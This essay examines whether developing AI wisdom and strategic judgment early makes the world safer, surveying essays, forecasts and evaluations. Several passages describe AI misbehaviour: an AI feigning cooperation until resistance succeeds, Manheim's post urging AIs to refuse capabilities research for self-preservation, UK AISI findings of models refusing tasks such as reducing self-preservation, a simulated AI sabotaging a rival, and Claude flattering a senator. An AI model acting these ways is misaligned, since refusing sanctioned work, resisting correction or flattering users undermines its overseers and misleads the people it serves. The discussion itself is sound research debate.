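# Whether advancing AI wisdom and strategic judgment is differentially safe

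## Wisdom, strategic judgment and what "differentially safe" means

Some researchers who work on AI risk want AI to become good at forecasting, planning, weighing options and giving sound advice before it becomes powerful in more dangerous ways. They expect humanity to make serious mistakes as AI grows more powerful, and they think that AI with good judgment could help people avoid some of them. Other researchers doubt that developing these abilities first would make anyone safer, because good judgment is also useful to people and AI systems with bad aims.

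Suppose a company builds an AI system that forecasts and plans well. A safety regulator uses it to help draft a rule on testing large AI models. The system predicts that developers will split one big training run into several smaller ones, each just under the rule's threshold, and it suggests wording that closes the gap. A developer who wants to release a risky model could use the same system to work out when the regulator will be busiest and which safety test they could drop without anyone noticing. An AI with the same skill, but with goals nobody meant it to have, might conclude that resisting its developers would fail this year and behave well until resistance would succeed.

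Whether the world is safer for having such a system in 2028 instead of 2030 depends on who uses it, what else arrives in those two years, and whether the regulator would have had something nearly as good anyway. It also depends on what the system is good at, and people in the debate have several different abilities in mind.

### Wisdom

Much of the vocabulary comes from an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024 with $25,000 in prizes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the judging, defined wisdom in the announcement as thinking or planning that is "good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of something smart but unwise is a plan in which each step follows cleverly from the one before, but the original purpose is forgotten and the plan ends up working against it. This could happen to a laboratory founded to make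 AI safe. It needs a leading model to influence the field, customers to pay for the model, and quick releases to win customers, so it cuts the safety testing it was founded to do.

On Cotton-Barratt's account, a thinker also needs wisdom to notice that an old way of dividing up the world rested on bad assumptions. So the definition covers errors in choosing a goal as well as errors in pursuing it. If wisdom includes doubt about one's own goals, a wiser AI might drop a bad one. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI that kills everyone to secure its position and regrets it after further thought; with more wisdom, he suggests, it might never have done so. But an AI could also avoid every large error by the standard of its goal without ever questioning the goal. More wisdom would then make it better at pursuing that goal, whatever it was. The definition allows both possibilities, and a fair part of the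 disagreement over early AI judgment is about which one to expect.

The competition drew 90 entries, and one of the runners-up, Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, rejected the definition. Delaney complained that "avoiding large-scale errors" made him think of generals and central planners, and that it is hard to distinguish from good thinking in general. He would use "wisdom" to mean the ability to form good views on important topics by intuition. He compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its "policy network", trained on vast numbers of games, proposes strong moves almost at once, and a search procedure then works through possible continuations. Delaney's wisdom corresponds to the network and careful reasoning to the search. The network proposes moves without giving reasons, which is why he would rather have AI whose reasoning people can check.

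Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, took a related view. He described much of wisdom as "amortised optimisation", which means solving a problem by drawing on past data and computation, such as that stored in customs and written knowledge, instead of searching for an answer afresh. One of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, objected in the comments published in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He pointed out that people who blindly copy inherited practices also draw on the past but are often unwise, whereas a wise person knows why a practice works and checks that it still applies. Manley's argument seems stronger here, because Laine himself expects stored experience to matter less as AI speeds up change, and people have very little experience with decisions about advanced AI.

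Psychologists also describe wisdom as metacognition, the monitoring and management of one's own thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) starts from problems that exact analysis cannot solve, for instance because the values at stake share no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People meet these problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what causes what. These strategies often work, but they need the right information, sometimes conflict, and can fail when circumstances change. So a wise person also manages the strategies by looking for missing facts, deciding which rule to trust when two disagree, and rejecting results that make no sense. In one example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because she recognises that the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

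In a less reassuring example from Johnson and colleagues, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused the loss. This habit is wise, but it helps the candidate equally whether or not the candidate deserves to win. They report that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and they suggest that wise AI might too. The finding is weak evidence about machines, since people have many other reasons to cooperate. Johnson and colleagues also list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

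### Strategic judgment

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing among plans when other actors are involved, the future is uncertain and results are delayed. The regulator in the opening example needs it because developers will react to the new rule, nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do, and the effects may take years to show.

An AI system has strategic competence when its strategic judgment is good enough to guide high-stakes, long-range decisions. The term is central to Wei Dai's *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026). Dai had earlier put his hopes in philosophical competence, meaning AI that reasons well about philosophical questions. Both abilities are hard to train because there is little or no real-world feedback on the answers, so training depends on what human evaluators think of them. Dai suspects that strategy is the easier target because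 people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and because grand strategy is continuous with smaller-scale strategy, which developers already find easier to train.

A person can have either strategic judgment or wisdom without the other. A general may brilliantly win a war that his country should never have started, and an adviser may see that the war is a mistake but have no idea how to persuade the cabinet.

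The arguments for and against early AI judgment rely on some of these notions more than others. People who want it because they expect humanity to blunder mostly mean wisdom in Cotton-Barratt's sense. The complaint that nobody can verify what a wise machine says applies mainly to wisdom as intuition, and the hope that wiser machines would be humbler and more cooperative comes from the work on metacognition. Nearly all the other arguments concern strategic judgment: whether AI advice could help bring about a pause in AI development, how much it would help a company that cuts corners, and what happens between rivals who can forecast each other's moves. The argument about faster AI research concerns a closely related ability that researchers call research taste, which is skill at choosing the problems, ideas and experiments worth pursuing.

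### Changing the order of arrival

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an idea he named differential technological development. He considered bans weak because someone will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially their sequence. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, research on vaccines and sensors should run ahead of biological weapons. Two decades later, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues presented what was to their knowledge the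 first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively and explore when it could be applied.

Bostrom considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it, in which case it is an advantage. AI judgment may well be such a development, and its effect on security would then depend heavily on who gets it first. Bostrom also thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was worth having early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it would meanwhile reduce other risks. Among other things, it "could advise us on policy". Today's advocates of early AI judgment want such advice before superintelligence arrives, because its arrival is one of the things they most want advice about.

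"Advancing AI judgment" can mean three things. A developer can improve a model's abilities, for example by training it on long-range planning. Someone can build an application on an existing model. Or a company or government can change who has access. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed an application in their entry to the AI Impacts competition. Their AI advisers for government would at first mostly summarise what human experts think, and would later take over more and more of the expert discussion. They would also answer questions that officials should have asked but did not. The early versions would depend more on suitable data and willing officials than on new model abilities. Access can change without any technical progress, for example when a ministry that had no such adviser buys a subscription.

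The distinction matters because a new ability is available for every use of the model, including harmful ones, while a tool for regulators helps regulators first, although others may copy the design. Forethought, a research organisation that favours building protective AI tools, draws a similar distinction in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) between speeding up beneficial applications and shaping the underlying technology. Forethought concedes that the line is somewhat blurred, because developers sometimes build the next generation of AI on an application of the previous one.

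### A comparison, and with what

An ability is differentially safe if its earlier arrival removes more danger than it adds, compared with the order in which things would otherwise have arrived. Such an ability can still do some harm. Suppose good strategic advice would come in 2030 without any special effort, and extra funding brings it forward to 2028. During those two years, some fraudsters and careless companies will plan better than they otherwise could. But if governments use the advice in that time to avoid one disastrous decision about AI, the earlier arrival may still reduce danger overall. An ability that never hurts anyone directly can fail to be differentially safe if the research behind it also brings every other kind of AI forward by two years, leaving people less time to prepare for the dangerous systems.

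Risk assessors already use part of this idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Differential safety also takes benefits and time into account.

Two people can agree about everything an ability does and still disagree about whether it is differentially safe, because they expect different things to happen without it. Johnson and colleagues accept that building wise AI would add risk compared with halting all AI progress, but they favour it because they expect the alternative to be rapid progress without wise metacognition. Forethought weighs the benefit of having an application earlier against how much better off the world would have been if AI as a whole had come later. A head start may also be short, since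 the market might have supplied the same tool a year or two later, though even a short one could matter at a crucial moment.

### Misalignment, advisers and self-improvement

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues define misalignment a little more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is distinct from incompetence, and a misaligned system may be very good at what it does. In the worst case, misalignment leads to takeover, in which an AI system or a group of them gains lasting control over humanity against its will.

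An AI adviser recommends and explains but does not itself act in the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, by contrast, as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks and affects its environment, for example by taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. The same model can serve in either role, depending on the software around it. The difference shrinks if people follow every recommendation the adviser makes, though someone still has a chance to refuse.

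Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) sets the threshold at a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had not reached it yet. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but people were still better at research taste and judgment, such as knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. This makes it awkward to call judgment protective, because it is also one of the abilities AI still lacked for fully automated AI research.

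There are three positions on developing AI judgment early. Supporters think humanity will handle the arrival of advanced AI badly without it. Dai thinks strategically competent AI could help bring about a pause in recursive self-improvement, but that the effort could backfire if the systems are misaligned. Opponents answer that good judgment is useful for any goal, including harmful ones. The three sides disagree on seven questions: whether anyone can advance judgment without advancing AI in general; whether better strategy would make a misaligned AI more dangerous; whether better judgment would speed up AI research; whether cautious or reckless actors gain more from AI advice; whether better forecasting prevents or causes conflict between rivals; whether good advice to each competitor can still produce a dangerous race; and what happens if only a few people have superhuman strategic advice.

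## The case for: the AI transition is short of wisdom, not capability

Supporters of early AI judgment start from a claim about what is scarce. Investors are pouring money into AI, and rival companies and countries are racing to build it, so it will become very capable without any help from people who worry about it. Nobody is supplying the judgment to handle it on anything like the same scale. Supporters differ on the details, but most of them rely on something like this argument:

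1. AI will keep getting more capable, because companies profit from it and countries fear falling behind.
2. How this turns out depends on a few decisions that nobody has faced before and that people may be unable to reverse.
3. Human judgment will not speed up as the technology does.
4. AI could supply much of the missing judgment before people have to make those decisions.

If all this is right, people should work to develop AI with good judgment early instead of leaving its timing to the market.

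### An older worry about power and wisdom

The complaint that wisdom lags behind power is much older than modern AI. In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described "a race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". He thought humanity had survived so far because people were too ignorant and incompetent to carry out their worst ideas. He warned that science was removing that protection, and that "increase of knowledge will be increase of sorrow" unless wisdom grew as fast as knowledge.

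In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Russell used "wisdom" to mean a sense of proportion, giving every important factor its due weight, and good sense about which ends to pursue. A physicist who studies the atom out of pure curiosity may end up giving "powerful lunatics" the means to destroy the human race. The physicist has plenty of knowledge but has never had time to think about anything outside physics.

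The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the line in *The Precipice* (2020) and agrees, describing the problem as "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". Ord's best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and expects it to keep rising if power keeps outgrowing wisdom. He admits that such numbers can't be precise.

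In these passages, all three want people to become wiser. Russell thought schools could teach wisdom, and Ord called for a moral revolution, which he expected to take time. Recent writers add that a machine could do part of the work. Russell's framing poses a problem for their proposal, though, because strategic judgment is largely skill in achieving goals. By his reasoning, more of that skill makes matters worse for anyone whose goals are foolish enough. His argument gives good support for AI that helps people work out which goals are worth having, but much less for AI that helps them reach the goals they already have.

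### Capability by default

On this view, AI capability will advance anyway, and a few cautious people who refuse to take part will hardly slow it down. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. They calculate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

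It is hard to dispute that capability will arrive if nobody intervenes. But a stronger claim, that it will arrive whatever anyone does, would undermine the supporters' own case. Whether to slow AI down is one of the things they most want advice on, and that advice is useless if nobody can slow it. MacAskill himself, as described below, wants governments to forbid companies from building certain systems. So the premise has to be that capability will arrive unless somebody powerful decides otherwise, which already gives decisions a good deal of weight.

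### A few large decisions

Ord's main example of how much can depend on a few people is the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under attack from American depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on any of the group's three other submarines, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The same day Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. President Kennedy had agreed beforehand to respond to this by striking Cuba at once, but he changed his mind. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war at 10 to 50 percent.

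The decisions clearly mattered, but it is less clear that the decision-makers lacked wisdom. American leaders assumed that the Soviets would respond to a conventional attack on Cuba with conventional weapons, because they did not know that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons there. An AI adviser reading the same intelligence reports would not have known this either, though a good one might have asked what would happen if the assumption was wrong. Arkhipov did not need a forecast. He was on the submarine by luck, and he stayed calm even though the temperature on board had passed 45 degrees.

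AI may also differ from nuclear weapons in this respect. Ord observes that a handful of people control nuclear weapons, whereas climate change results from everyone's choices, and he expects the new threats to resemble the weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect a rapid series of "grand challenges", among them new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Some of these do depend on decisions by a few governments, such as whether to sign a treaty on space. But people could also lose control gradually, as millions of firms and households hand one task after another to AI without anyone making a large decision. Advice to presidents would do little about that, so supporters of advancing AI wisdom would need tools that ordinary people use.

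### Slow brains and slow institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade to show what happens when technology speeds up but people don't. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later the first bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

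Human thinking doesn't speed up along with everything else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the acceleration to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have their own schedules. In 2020, a key meeting on whether to authorise Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the American drug regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

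This seems too obvious to need much defence, but it also limits what advice can achieve.

 

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even with superintelligent advisers, human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast decisions are made. An adviser might cut three weeks of reading to one afternoon, but a 15-day notice period would be no shorter, and a minister would still need to sleep. People could avoid the limit by letting the AI decide for them, but then it would no longer be an adviser.

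### What the tools would do

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes three clusters of AI tools worth developing sooner. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with moral philosophy, let people see what is coming and think clearly about it. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Risk-targeted tools each address a particular danger, for instance by automating AI safety research, protecting powerful models from theft or detecting a new virus early.

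*Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the chief executive of Elicit, which makes AI research tools, describes an epistemic tool. He imagines asking it what would happen if California tried to secede. The tool makes the question precise, then lays out several scenarios with a probability for each, and the user can open any step to see the evidence behind it. The chief executive thinks developers can build many such tools with current AI.

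Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the head start to be only weeks or months for the obviously profitable tools, and perhaps years for neglected ones. Even a short head start could matter if it changes which ability comes first. Suppose AI would otherwise automate capabilities research in March and safety research in June. Speeding up the safety tools by four months would reverse the order. To do that, people could collect data on past decision errors, write tests that developers can train against, persuade companies to set aside computing power, or prepare officials to use a tool as soon as it works. A group can do most of this by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often takes wide agreement.

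In January 2026 MacAskill proposed combining the two. Most plans for an international AI project would put all training above a certain amount of computation under the project's control. He objects, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, that this would stop companies from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous. He would give the project a monopoly only on large training runs that aim at AI able to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could go on building everything else, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase promises to encourage five abilities:

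- forecasting and strategic foresight
- policy analysis and advice
- ethical deliberation
- finding trades and treaties that benefit all sides
- rapid education for decision-makers and the public

MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". He hopes that systems superhuman only in these areas, as chess programs are only at chess, will arrive before more general ones. He also expects countries outside the project to feel less need to race if they can have these systems, and thinks a country can benefit when its rival has AI that finds good treaties.

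The note is unfinished, and MacAskill names two problems that might defeat the plan. The rules might miss some dangerous ability, or somebody might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. One reader added that "meaningfully automating AI research" would be hard to define exactly. MacAskill compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without a complete list of frauds. That is a fair answer for a company that deliberately breaks the rule, but it helps less if a model trained for policy analysis turns out to be good at planning experiments. Whether judgment can be separated from general ability in this way is a large, separate question. The name is also only partly accurate, because ethical deliberation is the only one of the five abilities that is mainly about ends in Russell's sense.

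### Whether wiser machines would be better ones

All these plans assume that people could rely on the machine's judgment. Johnson and colleagues offer some reason to hope so, claiming that better metacognition would make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe. A system that knew the limits of its knowledge would be less confident in unfamiliar situations. If it kept track of how it chose between strategies, it could explain its choices, and if it understood what its human partners could and couldn't do, it would work better with them. For safety, they would teach AI good habits of reasoning instead of trying to install the one right set of values. Their example is a bias towards doing nothing when an action might be harmful by any of several conflicting standards.

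The evidence for this is thin. Johnson and colleagues argue mostly by analogy that because metacognition does these things for people, it may do them for machines. They also cite failings of language models that metacognition should fix, such as inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Some techniques help a little. For example, asking a model whether it could be wrong leads it to mention possible errors and biases. But Johnson and colleagues report no experiment in which researchers trained a model to be wiser and found it safer. The work they cite on explainability counts against their argument, because models often make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. They also acknowledge that ordinary training could produce a system that imitates a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely.

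### Advisers twice as good

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, describes software that could do the strategic thinking of a management consultant, a think-tank researcher or a respected commentator. He considers it feasible with existing technology. He says the analysts he most trusts work mainly from public information, and that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, so they probably didn't get their jobs by being brilliant at it. He thinks people can learn gradually how far to trust such software. Developers could test it by having it forecast events, play strategy games, or predict what particular experts would conclude after long thought.

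People already rely on human intellectuals, who have biases and blind spots. Gooen asks them to imagine AI advisers about twice as good at this work as the best humans, and also safer to take advice from. Anyone who switched would be better off, and could then ask the new advisers whether to build stronger ones. He suspects that advisers a hundred times as good might not be safe, especially if they came quickly, which is why he would start with the modest kind and let them help to decide what comes next. (Chris Leong's "wisdom explosion", in which wise AI helps to make wiser AI, is a bolder relative of the idea.)

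The argument is convincing for one person choosing whom to listen to, provided that person can tell that the advisers are more reliable. It is weaker for the whole world, where reckless people get better advisers too. It also requires somebody who can stop at "twice as good" long enough to ask the question and act on the answer. Gooen expects a gradual rollout because people will be slow to trust the advisers. That delay makes it harder for the advice to arrive in time. He guesses that if transformative AI were five years away, building the advisers and earning institutions' trust might take three of those years. Elicit's chief executive describes a common expectation that superintelligence might arrive only 6 to 12 months after rapid, AI-driven progress begins. He thinks helping people adopt the tools may matter even more than building them.

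MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't avoid this hurry by waiting for superintelligence and asking it what to do, because some of the dangers will come before any superintelligence that people can trust, and some solutions have to be in place beforehand. For instance, an agreement to share power is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will have it.

### Whether judgment is what is missing

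Suppose the heads of five AI companies all believe they are moving dangerously fast. Each would slow down if the others did, but none will do it alone and lose customers to the rest. If each then buys an excellent AI adviser that warns that the company is moving dangerously fast, nothing changes, because they already knew that.

The main objection to the whole argument is that the shortage may be of good incentives, ways to make agreements, or willingness to listen, rather than wisdom. Despite what he said about wisdom, Russell thought much the same about war. In *The Impact of Science on Society* he wrote that passions such as suspicion, fear and lust for power were all that stood between humanity and a far better world, and that there was no physical or technical obstacle. He admitted that he did not know how to remove the distrust between East and West.

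Gooen concedes that when leaders make major decisions badly, the cause is more often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness than a lack of intelligence, and that someone they ignore is often already recommending the right move. Forecasters have developed methods that do much better than most pundits, yet few people use them, and he doubts that many would notice at first if AI made these methods 50% more accurate. He guesses that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. He offers these points to reassure people who fear that AI intellectuals would transform the world overnight, but they also suggest that AI intellectuals might not do much to prevent a catastrophe.

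Supporters reply that they have proposed coordination tools as well as forecasts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list such tools because local incentives can stop groups from reaching outcomes that would benefit everyone, and their example is going slowly enough with AI to be confident that it is safe. The five companies might each let an AI inspector examine their computing records and report only whether anyone had broken the agreed limit. Each company could then slow down without trusting its rivals' word or showing them its secrets. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, another Forethought project, adds cheap arbitration and negotiating systems that search for a deal using information each side keeps from the other.

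In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that AI advice can help people coordinate if enough of them have it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may keep quiet because she assumes few others agree. If she knows that nearly everybody has a trustworthy adviser, and that the advisers reason in similar ways, she can infer that others have probably reached the same conclusion and expect the same of her. Goldhaber hopes this common knowledge could produce a public majority large enough to halt a race to superintelligence, if the race really is dangerous. This would work only if nobody had built the advisers to push that conclusion. He lists several other ways it could fail: advisers may flatter their users, companies may bias them against worries about catastrophe, and trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than merely clever ones.

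The reply works for people who want an agreement but can't trust one another, because inspectors and common knowledge can make up for the missing trust. It works much less well for a company that expects to win the race and would prefer to run it, since that company has no reason to let inspectors in. A tool also can't make people listen. Russell imagined a go-between for two men, Mr A and Mr B, who hate each other and recite identical lists of each other's vices. Hearing what the other had said would at first make each man angrier, and only great patience might persuade them that the quarrel was ruining both. An AI mediator could be that patient, but both men would have to agree to talk to it. Gooen expects the first users of AI intellectuals to come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, who were also early enthusiasts for prediction markets. The advice may therefore first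 reach the people who need it least, since many in those communities have worried about AI for years.

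## The conditional case: strategically competent AI could help bring about a pause

Wei Dai hopes that AI advice could bring about a worldwide pause in recursive self-improvement. Dai's February 2026 post, *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, describes roughly this sequence. Someone deliberately makes AI systems of near-human ability better at strategy. These systems work out what would happen if they built more capable successors, and conclude that doing so is too dangerous for now because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They make this case to people, then help them arrange the pause.

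Suppose a laboratory asks its best model to plan the training of the next one. A model that is only good at engineering would just write the plan. A strategically competent model might add that nobody, including itself, could tell whether the new system had the intended goals. It might also point out that the nearest rival is four months behind and would probably agree to a mutual delay now, but not once it has caught up.

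Dai says these systems must already be aligned, since otherwise the effort could help them take over. The proposal therefore suits people who believe that near-human AI is probably aligned but that something will probably go wrong later. For example, today's alignment methods might fail on superintelligence, or humanity might get important philosophical questions wrong. People who expect the methods to work on superintelligence too have less need of a pause, and if the methods seem to have failed already, it makes no sense to want the systems to be better strategists. For this reason, one sympathetic commenter on the post could not decide which path was less risky, but expected strategic competence to improve whatever anyone did.

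Dai once hoped that aligned AI systems would help people align the next generation, but now expects them to be too poor at philosophical reasoning to do it well, and fears that fixing this may be too hard. Strategy looks easier to train, partly because developers can already train it on a smaller scale. They can score a model by how much money it makes running a simulated company for a year, but they have no similar measure for answers about what makes a life worth living. They also can't score a plan for pausing AI until somebody tries it, so the value of this training for a pause depends heavily on how well skill at small problems carries over to large ones. Dai has asked elsewhere whether AI can reason well where data is scarce without becoming much more capable in general.

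### Refusing to build a successor

David Manheim would like AI systems to stop capabilities research themselves, and he wrote *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* largely for near-future AI systems to read. He tells them that "self-improvement" is the wrong name for what companies want from them, because a model that builds a better model is building its own replacement, and the company will discard it when the replacement is ready. He adds that the company will try to give the successor the company's goals but will probably fail, and that whatever goals the successor ends up with are unlikely to match those of the model that built it. Manheim thinks even an AI with no concern for people should worry, since uncontrolled competition among AI systems could be almost as bad for them as for humanity.

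The law professor Peter Salib (2024) had already made a similar argument in more detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it, but the stronger AI starts to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the second AI a copy of the first one's goal may not help. If the first gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the second will get credit only for its own, and the two will compete for the same steel.

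Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself will go ahead if it cannot see the danger or has already solved alignment. An AI that sees the danger but cannot yet align its successor has good reason to wait, and Salib expects AI of roughly human ability to be in this position, as people are. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

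A comment on Manheim's post disputes the comparison with people. It argues that an AI as good at research as a top human might find fairly easy ways to become more capable while keeping its character, for instance by choosing its own training material. It could experiment on copies of itself, and it would know that the method that produced it works on minds like its own. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that several commenters mention, an AI works out how to align its successor to itself instead of to its developers. An AI that could do this would have no self-interested reason to stop, and people would be no safer.

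An AI system might also reason as companies do, and decide that if it refuses to do the work, another company's AI will do it anyway. Salib thinks AI systems could overcome such problems more easily than people, citing results in algorithmic game theory. Another commenter was also hopeful, arguing that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AI would be less unsure.

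Dai raises two objections to refusal. First, the AI systems may not be strategically competent enough to refuse, just as many people are not refusing to do this work now. Second, refusal is a kind of misalignment, because the AI is not doing what its developers intend, so companies could probably remove it with ordinary training or control methods. Manheim largely concedes the second point, admitting that companies can punish refusal or try again until a model complies.

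Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) give some indirect support to Dai. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused tasks, mainly when asked to change a model's behaviour in ways they objected to, such as making it less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes they objected that an AI should not help to train itself without proper human oversight. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 seldom refused. Models working alone sometimes gave in after two or three rounds of automatic reminders that the task was unfinished. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the institute's researchers until the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered.

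UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in a later round of testing. The institute calls this an improvement because most of the tasks were safety research. The tests therefore don't show how models would respond to a request for pure capabilities research, and the cause of the change is unclear. Still, refusals that were common in one generation of models had nearly vanished a few releases later, and a company that disliked the kind of refusals Manheim wants would have strong reason to try to eliminate them too.

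People have also acted out AI refusal in tabletop games about the arrival of advanced AI. In one game that a commenter described to Manheim, all the AI characters were misaligned, and they declined to build superintelligences that they did not expect to be able to control. In another, the American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted ran the labs, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Because humans played the AIs, the games are poor evidence of how real AIs would behave. Still, the second game shows, uncomfortably, that an AI able to withhold its work can also make demands.

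In Dai's proposal, AI systems argue for a pause and help arrange it, but people still decide. Because the systems don't impose a pause by going on strike, they avoid the problem of disobedience. Dai's other objection still applies, since a company that can train a model not to refuse can also train it not to object. One commenter on Manheim's post found it hard to imagine a laboratory listening to an automated researcher that recommended a pause. The commenter reasoned that its best arguments might be hard for people to follow, the staff would badly want to continue, and the leadership would press them to train the objection away.

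### Advisers for everyone

Ben Goldhaber's version depends less on any one laboratory, because the warning comes from AI advisers that people across society already use. His *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes hypothetical AI systems that analyse policy by running simulations and mapping the possible results of a decision. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that might follow once AI designs better AI. If an uncontrolled one were likely, good advisers should notice it and warn against it.

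The advisers would need reliable methods for finding the truth, and enough of those methods in common to trust one another's reasoning. As the previous section described, this might let the public see that most people had reached the same conclusion, and Goldhaber hopes for something similar between governments. A government that fears a rival's AI project may be tempted to sabotage it, but the two sides are less likely to blunder into a conflict if their advisers explain the situation in the same way. The advisers could also suggest hardware and institutions for checking that everyone keeps an agreement. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisers to recommend a pause. People will have no reason to trust the recommendation if they suspect that the developers chose it in advance.

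He names three ways the plan could fail. The first is that developers may train the concern away, since they profit from AI development. Some existing models do favour AI, though not necessarily because anyone intended it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models usually ranked AI first when they included it in advice on investment, study or careers. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary they predicted by about 10%. Bias towards a model's own developer is harder to find. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models judged a post about whether language models would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same odds when the post tagged OpenAI, their own developer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly lower odds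 when the post tagged Google.

Flattery is another danger. Goldhaber wants an adviser to behave like a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else, and who also has duties to the public. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a video of himself asking Claude about a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude preferred targeted rules on data use. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules, and Claude immediately called itself naive and endorsed the moratorium. A writer for Techdirt (2026) then told Claude that he was writing an article to show how silly such interviews are, and got answers that criticised the video. Some change of mind might have been reasonable, since Sanders had offered a real argument, but an adviser that gives in so completely to one objection would probably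 also give in to a chief executive who objected from the other side.

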